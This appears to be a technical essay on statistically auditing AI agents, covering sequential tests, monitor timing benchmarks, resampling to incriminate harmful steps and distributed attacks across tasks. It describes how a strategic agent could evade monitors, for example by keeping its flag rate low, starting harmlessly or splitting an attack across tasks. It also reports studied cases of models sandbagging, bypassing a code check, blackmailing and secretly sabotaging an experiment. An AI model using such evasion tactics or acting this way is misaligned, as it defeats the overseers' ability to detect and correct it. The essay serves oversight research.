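*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses this to detect when software has lost the object it is following in a video, without a model of what failure looks like. At each frame, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(ε − M), where M is a quality score between 0 and 1, ε is the lowest acceptable average and λ is a bet whose size depends only on earlier frames. The flag example has the same form. If F is 1 for a flag and 0 for a quiet step, the multiplier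 1 + 2.2(F − 1/11) is 3 for a flag and 0.8 for a quiet step.

However, an opponent can exploit a wrong guess. If a harmful run sets off flags on 2 of every 11 steps, twice the rate for an honest run, the evidence typically grows by only 1.7% per step and takes about 170 steps to reach 20. If the run sets off flags on fewer than about 17% of steps, the evidence tends to shrink.

A long harmless start also makes a later attack harder to detect. Sixteen quiet steps reduce the evidence to 0.028, and it then takes six flags in a row to trigger the alarm instead of three. The auditor can limit this effect by dividing the starting evidence into twenty equal parts and adding one part to the test at each of the first twenty steps. The total is still a test martingale, so the false alarm limit holds, and four flags in a row are enough to trigger the alarm after sixteen quiet steps. But if the attack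 begins at the first step, the alarm then takes six flags in a row instead of three.

### Learning the odds from past runs

In practice, suspicion scores depend on each other and nobody knows their exact probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the likelihood ratio from past runs instead. It uses the scores that a verifier, usually another AI model, gives to an agent's steps to predict early on whether the agent will end with a wrong answer.

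For each step number, they train a simple classifier that estimates the chance of success from all the scores so far. The evidence, which they call a density ratio, is then

(chance of failure / chance of success, given the scores) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

If 75% of all runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 50% chance of success, the evidence is 1 × 3 = 3. The second factor removes the effect of the overall failure rate, so the evidence depends only on the scores.

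Ville's threshold of 1/α requires an exact ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues have only an estimate, so they set the threshold using a second group of past runs. They record the highest evidence that each successful run in this group reached, and choose a threshold high enough that, with a stated confidence, no more than a share α of future successful runs will cross it. For a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence, they need at least 59 successful runs. If 5% of successful runs exceed some level, the chance that all 59 stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, so the highest value among the 59 can serve as the threshold. With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, which is too high for 95% confidence, so the method never raises an alarm. Lin and colleagues also set DreamGuard's thresholds from the highest scores of safe runs.

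Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, using two tool-using agents and a model that reasons step by step. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false alarm limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | Failed runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
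| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Among the methods that kept to the limit, E-valuator caught the most failures on all six datasets. On a set of mathematics problems with a 30% limit, it also ended failing runs sooner, after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. These limits are much looser than most organisations could accept for stopping an agent's work. In one setting on the mathematics problems, stopping early saved 16% of the computation but reduced the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%.

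Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, are less convinced that the learned ratio is worth the trouble. They compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the latest score, using mathematics problems and two collections of harmful conversations. E-valuator caught more of the wrong answers and more of the harm in one collection, while the simple threshold caught more of the harm in the other. The simple threshold consistently raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution for wrong answers. They measured delay only in the runs that each method caught, so part of the difference may come from harder cases that only E-valuator eventually caught. They also confirmed that the second calibration step matters. Without it, using the plain threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two mathematics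 agents.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. Every method caught nearly all the harm when the scores came from a model trained for that kind of conversation, but less than 80% when they came from a general safety model. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the agent's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of wrong answers detected fell from over 90% to about 50%, with false alarms limited to 30%.

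E-valuator's guarantee limits false alarms, and it holds even against a strategic agent because it depends only on successful runs resembling past ones. The guarantee does not extend to detection. The classifier learns from ordinary wrong answers, where the agent is trying to succeed and its scores fall as it goes wrong. An agent with a hidden aim may complete its assigned task correctly and score high throughout. Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting harmful runs only as a future use. The method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but that would require past attacks that resemble future ones, and an adaptive agent has a strong incentive to make its attacks different.

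With only 59 past runs, the threshold is the highest evidence in any of them, so one undetected attack among them could raise it to a level that similar attacks never exceed. A larger set, in which the threshold no longer depends on the single highest run, also reduces this risk.

### Too early or too late

A monitor that stops every run at the first step prevents all harm, so the timing of alarms matters as much as their number. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested timing on 1,139 simulated runs in kitchens, laboratories and digital workplaces. In each run, an agent that puts efficiency before safety heads towards an accident. For example, it learns that some files are tagged as critical, and later gives a command to delete them all without confirmation. The window for intervention opens at the first sign of danger and closes at the step that would make the harm irreversible.

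Sun and colleagues gave the runs to 16 models, one turn at a time, and let each model decide when to interrupt. The best, GPT-4o, interrupted inside the window and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs, compared with an average of 28.2% across the models. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of runs too early and only 0.4% too late.

The headline figure is worse than a score for timing alone would be, because models must also name the risk. GPT-4o was neither early nor late in 68% of runs. It wrote the first draft of the labels, which may have helped it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second labeller, did worse than average. Since every run contains a hazard, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would interrupt harmless work.

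Many of the early stops seem to be reactions to single words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. Gemini 2.5 Pro then stopped inside the window instead of early in 115 runs, while QwQ-32B, which had stopped early about as often in the first test, made that change in only 27. Smaller models also had trouble when no particular words signalled the danger. In one case, an agent set a laboratory steriliser too hot, and the only signs were rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal.

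The models in this test are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on five other collections, which contain safe runs as well as unsafe ones. They defined a miss as an unsafe run in which the monitor did not intervene by the last step at which it could still prevent the harm.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs left alone |
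|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe (8B) | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe (4B) | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |

The two tests are too different to measure progress between them, but the newer models clearly do much better than stopping every run. They are still far from good enough to stop agents on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol interrupted 17.5% of safe runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, it would stop about 175 harmless runs in every 1,000 and, on average, fewer than one harmful run. Most of the test runs were also short, with few actions before the harm, so they don't measure how well a monitor keeps track over hundreds of steps.

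StepSafe is a small model that Gu and colleagues trained to decide when to intervene. It can let an action proceed, ask a clarifying question or block the action. Training rewarded it for letting actions proceed before the first sign of risk, asking while an answer could still avert the harm, and blocking at the last moment when prevention was possible. Gu and colleagues also had the model write rules from its own false alarms, and kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested without clearing any known violations. In unsafe runs, the smaller version first intervened at the last step at which harm could be prevented 29.7% of the time, one step before that 29.4% of the time, and earlier still 19.5% of the time. In 21.3% of unsafe runs, it intervened too late or not at all. Late stops were therefore a problem here, unlike in PASTABench.

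Much of the difficulty in deciding when to intervene is judging whether anything will go wrong. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) shows this for tutoring, where an AI teacher follows a student's reasoning and decides when to step in. GPT-5.2 interrupted at least 95% of the students who would have reached the right answer alone, on average within the first 15% of their reasoning. When it could see the whole solution and whether the answer was correct, it interrupted at most 6% of them, and its remaining interruptions came about halfway through.

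### When the agent can react to the first reading

These tests all use recorded runs, so the agent can't change its plan when suspicion rises. Avenhaus and Zamir's sum test assumes that timing doesn't matter, but they also study a two-period game in which timing matters and the operator may back out.

The operator again needs a critical amount of material, now set to 1, and takes some part m of it in the first period. Both players then see the first balance. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or waits. If the inspector waits, the operator either takes the rest or retreats, and after the second balance the inspector decides again. The payoffs for a successful theft are the same as before. In the version solved numerically, after an alarm the operator loses b and the inspector loses a, whether or not there was a theft. If the inspector doesn't raise an alarm in the first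 period, any material already gone adds a loss of d × m. For an AI agent, m would be the part of the attack it has already carried out.

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that in equilibrium both players use thresholds:

- The inspector raises an alarm in the first period if the balance is above a fixed level. In the second period the level depends on the first balance, and the higher the first balance was, the less it takes to set off the alarm.
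- The operator retreats if the first balance is too high. The more material he has already taken, the higher the balance has to be before he gives up.

If there is no penalty for delay, the inspector normally waits and tests the sum at the end, as before. As the penalty rises, the inspector acts earlier. The table shows results for a = 0.7 and b = 1.2, with equally accurate balances and a correlation of −0.6 between them.

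| Cost of delay, d | First-period alarm level | Part taken in the first period | Total false alarm rate | Thefts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.83 | 50% | 15% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 43% | 16% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 1.41 | 30% | 20% | 56% |

When the loss from delay becomes twelve times as large, the first-period alarm level falls by half, but the inspector detects hardly any more thefts. The operator responds to the stricter early test by shifting more of the theft to the second period. The early test is also weak because the measurement error in these examples is as large as the critical amount. From the figures in the table, the first balance alone catches about 1%, 7% and 13% of thefts, so most detection still happens at the second balance.

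A heavier penalty deters theft but can make undetected theft more likely. With a = 0.8 and d = 0.05, raising the penalty b from 0.4 to 6 reduces the chance that the operator attempts a theft from 87% to 41%. Because theft is less likely, the inspector becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm, and the chance of missing a theft rises from 14% to 84%. The overall chance of an undetected theft first rises from 12% to 38%, then falls slightly to 35% at b = 6. The inspector can avoid this increase by committing to thresholds slightly stricter than the equilibrium ones, which makes honest behaviour the operator's best choice.

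In the equilibrium that Avenhaus and Zamir compute, the operator never retreats, although he is free to. Any balance high enough to make him retreat also leads the inspector to raise the alarm. If the inspector knew the operator would give up after a certain reading, she would gain nothing by waiting for the second balance, and raising the alarm immediately would avoid the loss from delay. Avenhaus and Zamir strongly suspect, but do not prove, that every equilibrium has this form. They also expect thresholds to remain the right kind of strategy in games with more periods.

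The option to retreat could matter more for AI agents than it does in the game. In the game, the operator loses as much from an alarm after a retreat as from an alarm after a completed theft, whereas an agent that drops its plan early often risks little. The auditor should therefore keep the suspicion scores secret. It should also either wait until it has enough evidence to act before pausing a run for review, or pause some runs at random so that a pause reveals little.

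The harm that delay can cause also differs from step to step. It is close to zero while the agent reads files and large just before it sends something out or deletes it, so using one alarm level for the whole run is wasteful. In the flag example, the auditor could stop any run when the evidence reaches 20, and have a person read the run before an irreversible step if the evidence is at 5 or more. Two flags with no more than two quiet steps would be enough to reach 5. By Ville's inequality, at most 20% of honest runs ever reach 5, and a person would read only those still at 5 or more when an irreversible step comes up.

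## Resampling a step and building incriminating evidence

An alarm or a random audit may turn up a step that looks harmful but that the agent may have had an innocent reason to take. The auditor can often investigate by resampling, which means running the agent again from the same point to see what else it would have done. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so each run can turn out differently. A nuclear inspector can't rerun a plant operator's decision in this way. Researchers in AI control have tested resampling on simulated tasks and found that it can help a monitor catch harmful steps.

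Fresh draws can show whether a step was unusual for this agent. They can also help with incrimination, which means gathering evidence that a harmful step reflects the agent's disposition and not an accident. Unusual steps are often less incriminating, because a harmful step that no draw repeats may have been a slip. If most draws repeat the harmful step, it was normal for this agent, which is a worse sign.

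### Ranking the step among fresh draws

Suppose the auditor takes n fresh draws of a step, without executing them, and a monitor scores the draws and the executed step for suspiciousness. If the executed step came from the same process as the draws, the n + 1 versions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no scores tie, the executed step is then the most suspicious with probability 1/(n + 1). With 20 draws, this is 1/21, or 4.8%.

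*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains why such results need no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The monitor can even be a bad one, in which case the test detects little but its false alarm rate stays the same. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the general version to compare new data with a clean reference set:

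p-value = (1 + number of draws that score at least as high)/(n + 1)

If two of 20 draws score at least as high as the executed step, the p-value is 3/21, or 14%.

This argument holds whether or not the agent is honest. If an agent attacks half the time, about half of its fresh draws will also be attacks, so the executed attack won't stand out. The rank test is useful for harmful acts that the agent rarely takes, and for steps that didn't come from its normal process, for example because someone had altered its instructions.

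Harmless runs also often have a step that ranks first. If the auditor tests all 20 steps of an honest run with 20 draws each, at least one step ranks first with probability 1 − (20/21)²⁰ = 62%. Using ranks alone, the auditor would need 390 draws per step to keep that probability below 5%. Requiring a high suspicion score as well, or feeding the ranks into a running test like the one in the previous section, takes fewer draws. The ranks are independent if every step has its own draws, but reusing one set of reference draws makes them dependent. Bates and colleagues show that, with a shared reference set, a standard way of combining p-values designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% in large samples when there are three times as many test points as reference points.

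### Harm that no draw repeats

Now suppose the auditor reads every draw and always recognises harm. Let p be the probability that the agent takes a harmful step at this point. The executed step is harmful and all n draws are harmless with probability

p(1 − p)ⁿ

The harm rarely happens if p is small, and it will probably happen again in the resamples if p is large. The chance that it happens and then doesn't recur in n resamples, p(1 − p)ⁿ, is highest at p = 1/(n + 1). For n = 20, that maximum is 1/21 × (20/21)²⁰ = 1.8%, so an agent that wants to do harm once and have it pass for a fluke can't succeed more often than that, whatever p it chooses.

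| Chance of a harmful step, p | Harmful step ranks above all 20 draws | At least one draw repeats the harm | Harm occurs and no draw repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 36% | 64% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 99% | 0.2% |

The second column assumes that the monitor scores every harmful version above every harmless one. The 1.8% is an upper bound on the probability that harm occurs and resampling doesn't repeat it. Once harm has occurred, the chance of finding no repeat can be much higher. It is 82% in the first row, so an auditor who has caught a rare harmful act will usually fail to reproduce it.

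If the auditor recognises harm in only half of the harmful draws, the limit doubles to 3.6%. This assumes that each draw is a new chance to notice the harm, but an auditor who doesn't understand why an act is harmful will probably miss it in all 20 draws.

If the auditor takes draws at every step and stops the run at the first harmful draw, the probability that harm gets through without warning is at most 4.8% for a run of any length. This is much lower than the 36% limit from adding up 1.8% for each step of a 20-step run. At the first step where any of the 21 versions is harmful, harm gets through without warning only if the executed version is the only harmful one. Because the versions are exchangeable, the probability of that is at most 1/21.

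An attack that needs two recognisably harmful steps is even harder to pass off as a fluke. The chance that both steps occur and no draw repeats either is at most 0.018², or 0.03%. But often each step looks harmless on its own. Draws of single steps then don't expose the attack, so the auditor has to let each draw continue to the end and judge it as a whole. With 20 such continuations from a point before the attack began, the chance that the attack occurs and no continuation repeats it is again at most 1.8%.

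### When the draws are a fair comparison

These limits hold only if the draws are independent given the history and the history is clean. Suppose an agent hides a harmful script among the test files at step 3 and runs the tests at step 8. Every draw of step 8 may also run the tests, and they all look ordinary because the harmful script is already in the files. A bad history can also make an agent look worse than it is. If an outsider has planted an instruction in a document the agent read earlier, most draws may follow it, even if the agent would never have acted that way without it.

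*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, shows how much the starting point can matter. They gave a model a number-guessing game in which it could cheat, and restarted two of its attempts at every tenth paragraph of reasoning. The model cheated often from every restart of one attempt, but in the other, cheating had almost disappeared by the restart at paragraph 30. The choice of first paragraph alone changed the cheating rate from 38% to 65%. An auditor should therefore start from the last point at which the record shows nothing incriminating, then move forward to find where the harm becomes likely.

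Running the whole task again does not give a comparable version of step 12, because the runs may have diverged by then. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) notes that only the first action is sure to follow the same prompt in every run. To resample a later step, the auditor has to restore the record and the files from just before it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behaviour, therefore recommends saving the message history and copies of the file system. If the agent used a live outside service, an exact replay may be impossible, so the essay suggests having a language model imitate the service's answers.

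The draws also have to vary as the agent normally does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, at first produced identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs, because the provider's system did not fully apply the randomness setting. Mehta had to change a second setting to get real variation. If 20 draws are all copies of a single one, the 1.8% limit becomes p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. Earlier draws can also affect later ones by changing a database they share. The agent must also not be able to tell a draw from the real run, because it could then behave well only in the draws.

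The auditor should decide what counts as a repeat before looking at the draws. In a test of compliance decisions, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet repeated its decision in 82% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 44%. For an audit, the effect of a step usually matters more than how the agent produced it. If the executed step emailed customer data to an outsider, a draw that uploads the same data to a public site should count as a repeat.

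### Repeated work in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects divide scientific calculations among strangers' home computers, and some volunteers fake results to get credit for work they haven't done. *BOINC* (2019) describes a widely used platform that sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to more computers until enough agree.

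On *SETI@home* (2025), which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, this duplication used half of the computing power. The project then stopped duplicating most jobs for computers with a good record, but still checked some at random, which cut the share of computing power used for duplication to a few percent. BOINC goes further and lets the chance of a check fall towards zero as a computer's record grows. That would be risky with a strategic agent, which can behave well until checks become rare, so an auditor should keep a minimum rate of checks.

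The recurrence limit has a close relative in this field. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, considers a project that checks a share q of the results and throws out everything from a computer caught cheating. A saboteur who cheats rarely does little damage, and one who cheats often gets caught. With n results per computer and a share f of saboteurs, the share of bad results that survive is at most about

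f/(1 − f) × 1/(qne)

where e is about 2.718. With 20% saboteurs, 50 results each and checks on 10% of them, this is 1.8%. The checks make the project only about 11% slower, while duplicating every job at least doubles the work. For very low error rates, Sarmenta finds that a combination works best. With 20% saboteurs, voting alone would need to repeat each job more than 32 times to reach an error rate of one in a million. A method that also uses spot checks and each computer's record needs about three times the original work.

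The comparison has limits, because all 20 draws come from the same suspect agent, whereas two strangers' computers that agree are probably both right. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) notes that duplication cannot guarantee correct results when workers collude, although checking a small share of the results directly can still deter selfish workers from cheating. Agreement among the draws therefore does not show that a step is safe, and someone or something other than the agent has to judge whether the repeated act is harmful.

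### How much four repeats prove

Suppose an agent has taken a harmful step, and the auditor takes 20 fresh draws from the same point. An honest agent would make this error in 1% of draws, and an agent with a harmful disposition would do it in 20%. Four of the 20 draws repeat the act. The likelihood ratio in favour of a harmful disposition is then

(0.20/0.01)⁴ × (0.80/0.99)¹⁶ = 160,000 × 0.033 ≈ 5,300

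If the auditor gave a harmful disposition a probability of 1 in 1,000 before seeing the draws, the odds were 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 5,300 gives about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. An auditor who started at 1 in 100,000 would end at 5%.

Assuming a 20% rate favours the conclusion that the agent is harmful, because it matches the observed share exactly. If every rate from 0 to 100% were equally plausible for a harmful agent, each possible number of repeats would have probability 1/21. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1,150 and the final probability 54%.

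The honest error rate matters more:

| Honest errors per draw | Likelihood ratio for 4 repeats in 20 | Final probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,300 | 84% |
| 2% | 390 | 28% |
| 5% | 16 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% |

This rate has to apply to the situation under investigation. An average over all tasks can be far too low because honest mistakes often repeat. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where the model took at most two different paths in ten runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 25%. These were ordinary wrong answers to factual questions, but they show that a model can repeatedly make the same mistake without any bad intent.

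Even a small doubt about how often honest agents make the error can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that the rate is 1%, but sees a 10% chance that the situation is confusing and the rate is 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 5,300 to 10, and the final probability falls to 1%. More draws would not help much, because they can't distinguish a harmful agent from a confused honest one that errs equally often.

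The doubt should often be larger than 10%, because auditors investigate situations in which the act has already happened once. If honest agents make the error 20% of the time in one situation out of 100, and 0.1% of the time in the other 99, about two-thirds of honest errors come from the one confusing situation. Four repeats in 20 resamples then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5.

### Changing the situation

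An auditor can test whether an action came from confusion or disposition by removing the possible cause of confusion and resampling the step. In the earlier example, the auditor's estimate that the agent was harmful had fallen to 1%. If clearer instructions reduce an honest agent's error rate to 1% but leave a harmful agent's rate at 20%, four repeats of the action in 20 new samples would raise that estimate to 98%. No repeats would lower it to about 0.01%.

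Singh and colleagues studied a test in which DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions. The model had read a document saying that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would make it unlearn the skill. It underperformed in 60.5% of runs, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. But its reasoning showed that it was often unsure whether the user wanted a low score. When Singh and colleagues made the user's intention clear, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero. Counting repeats alone would have seemed to give strong evidence that both models were protecting themselves.

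*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found a benign explanation. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. One of its examples falls between an accident and deliberate harm. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to a software library, but existing errors in the code blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model got around the block instead of fixing the errors, as its instructions required. The researchers tested two explanations:

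- If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that another agent in the same position need not fix the errors, and it never did.

They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut, as it might have if it were trying to hide it. The researchers concluded that the model did tend to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly going against the user. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. Because nobody can look up a model's true motive, the related paper *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments.

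A model's own explanation is useful for finding hypotheses but is weak proof. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models that had blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario, resampling 100 times from each sentence of their reasoning. Sentences that laid out a plan had much more effect on whether the model went on to blackmail than sentences about self-preservation, which had almost none. An auditor who quoted a line about survival as the motive would probably have been wrong.

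Changing the situation can also make a guilty agent look innocent. An agent that causes harm only when it has a plausible excuse will stop once the auditor removes the excuse, just as a confused agent would. The auditor can look for other signs of guilt, such as attempts to hide the act, but a capable agent may leave few.

Auditors can also compare an agent with other models in the same scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a fictional laboratory where the agent objected to a planned experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did in their 200 runs combined, so Gemini's behaviour is unlikely to be a random slip. Gemini might still behave differently in real work, because the researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing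 it on Gemini, and the model remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Twenty runs leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for the rate of recurrence is about 34% to 74% if the behaviour repeats in 11 runs, and 1% to 24% if it repeats in one. Even with no repeats, a true rate of 16% remains possible. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not enough to rank models. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a complaint from the UK's AI Security Institute that many tests for scheming rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Without a control, an auditor can't tell which row of the table above applies.

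### What draws cost

Three runs of one of Mehta's questions cost between $0.03 and $0.15, so 20 would cost $0.20 to $1. These runs had only about five steps, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 82 on coding tasks, about 15 times as many. If the cost grew in proportion, 20 runs of a coding task would cost up to $15. The actual cost would probably be higher because the agent has to reread a longer record at each step. The experts who traced failures for Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes per failure, which would cost $27 at $60 an hour.

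Draws of a single step are much cheaper. At Mehta's prices, a step costs roughly 0.2 to 1 cent. For the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 steps each, 20 draws of every step would cost $800 to $4,000. The rank test can use far fewer, because the auditor can stop as soon as one draw scores at least as high as the executed step. After j draws, the executed step is still in first place with probability 1/(j + 1), so an ordinary step needs on average

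1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 = 3.6 draws

The false alarm rate is the same as with all 20, and the total cost falls to between about $140 and $720. *Don't Overthink It* (2026), which uses draws to improve an agent's decisions, saves calls in a similar way. It takes a few draws at each step and adds more only when they disagree.

Establishing the limit of 1.8% takes more work because someone has to examine every draw. At one minute each, 20 draws would take 20 minutes, almost as long as a full investigation by Zhang's experts. Grouping identical draws saves some of this time, since Mehta's models produced only 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs. A monitor could read the draws instead, but the limit would then depend on how much harm the monitor recognises.

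Building incriminating evidence takes the most human time, because people have to think of innocent explanations, design a fair test for each one and check that the agent understood the change as intended. An organisation that starts such an investigation after every alarm will soon run out of investigators. It makes more sense to rank all flagged steps automatically, resample each one that still looks serious 20 times, and investigate fully only when the harm recurs or a single occurrence would be grave enough to justify it.

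## Harm spread across tasks and agents

An auditor can check a run with every method described so far and still miss that it is part of a larger attack. Suppose an agent copies a table of customers into a shared folder to write a report. The next day, another agent loosens the folder's permissions so that an automatic build can read it. In a third task, an agent invites an outside contractor to the folder. Each task has an ordinary reason, so an auditor who judges each one alone sees nothing to object to, but the customer data has now left the company. This is a distributed attack, meaning a multi-step attack whose steps lie in different tasks, runs or agents.

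### Why pooling everything fails

To detect harm spread across tasks, an auditor can add up suspicion scores over tasks, as the sum test does over steps. Suppose an attack raises the scores by a total of 10, and each task's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor adds up n tasks and accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the detection probability is Φ(10/√n − 1.645).

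| Tasks in the sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 9% |

The harmless tasks add only noise to the sum, as extra steps do in a long run. With 1,000 tasks, the sum's detection rate is barely higher than its false alarm rate.

Judging the tasks separately is no better. Suppose ten of the 1,000 tasks carry a signal of 1 each. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor needs a threshold of 3.88 for each task, and at least one of the ten harmful tasks scores above it only 2% of the time. Higher criticism doesn't help either, because whatever threshold the auditor picks, the attack raises the number of scores above it by at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

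The auditor would detect the attack 94% of the time by adding up the scores of the right ten tasks, but finding those tasks is difficult. Choosing the ten tasks with the highest scores won't work, because the ten highest of 1,000 harmless scores add up to about 27 by chance, far more than the attack's total of 10.

### Grouping by what the harm has to share

The auditor therefore has to form the groups before looking at the scores. The pieces of an attack usually have to share something, such as a target system, a credential, a code repository or a recipient. Suppose the 1,000 tasks touch 100 repositories, ten tasks each, and the whole attack goes through one repository. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the test for each group needs a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/100) = 0.05%, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.28 standard deviations. The attack raises its group's score by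 10/√10 = 3.16 standard deviations, so the test flags that group with probability Φ(3.16 − 3.28) = 45%.

The auditor usually doesn't know what the harmful tasks have in common. Testing five different groupings, with 100 groups each, lowers the detection probability to 29%. Relying on a single wrong grouping lowers it further. If the ten harmful tasks share a recipient but are in ten different repositories, grouping by repository flags one of those repositories only 1.5% of the time. Even with the right kind of grouping, an attack split evenly between two repositories sets off an alarm in either one only 9% of the time.

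The best things to group by are therefore those an attacker can't easily replace. Any attack on a particular production database has to touch that database, whereas an attacker can easily create a new email address. The agent's name is a weak choice. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that agents, unlike people, don't have a single identity that is hard to clone, and that behaviour can't identify an agent because the same prompt may lead to different actions.

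A 5% false alarm rate for the whole batch is stricter than many auditors need. If they allow 5% for each group instead, the test flags the right group 94% of the time, along with about five harmless groups, which adds 50 harmless tasks to read. With five groupings, the test would flag about 25 harmless groups containing up to 250 tasks, so each extra grouping uses up part of the audit budget. Very large groups bring back the original problem, since grouping by a repository that every task touches is the same as pooling everything.

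Auditors can also group tasks by similarity. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests this on cyberattacks split across many accounts or contexts. Its monitor clusters information from different transcripts and sends only the rare suspicious clusters to a language model to review together. It caught more attacks, and caught them earlier, than a comparable monitor that judged each transcript alone. An attacker who worked hard to disguise the tasks could still hide some evidence and complete part of the attack.

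### Records and privacy

Grouping works only if all logs record the shared item in the same form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every agent's actions and messages under an identifier that distinguishes copies of the same agent. Without such identifiers, an auditor can't tell one copy that took ten unusual steps from ten copies that took one each. The agents shouldn't be able to write or change the identifiers.

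Anyone who reads these logs can list everything that agents sent to one recipient, or did for one employee, and learn what that person works on and with whom. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests storing a hash of each sensitive input, which is a short code computed from the data. Two tasks that used the same file then have matching hashes, and the log doesn't need to contain the file. This protection is limited because anyone who can guess an email address can compute its hash and look for a match. Comparing hashes also misses near-copies, since changing one character changes the hash.

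*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can be linked to a person or company without that identity becoming public. An auditor could therefore group tasks under pseudonyms and look up the names only when a group looks suspicious enough.

Different organisations may also hold different parts of the records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that had caused it. The service under attack can see the harmful actions but not the session that produced them. The model's vendor has detailed logs of that session but no efficient way to find it among all the others.

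### Cash deposits split to avoid a report

Banks have had to group small transactions for decades. Since 1972, US rules have required them to report cash transactions over $10,000, and these reports help the police trace criminal money. People could avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up related transactions.

Under the current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all its domestic branches count together. Two $6,000 deposits by one person at different branches on Monday therefore require a report if the bank knows about both, but the rule doesn't add a deposit on Monday to one on Tuesday.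 Other rules partly cover this gap by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report and by requiring banks to file a separate report on any that look deliberately split.

The bank's knowledge matters because the people handling the cash may each see only one of the transactions. FinCEN, the Treasury office that runs the system, considered a customer who wired money to the same person through two agents of one company on the same day. The company knew about both transactions, although neither agent knew about the other's.

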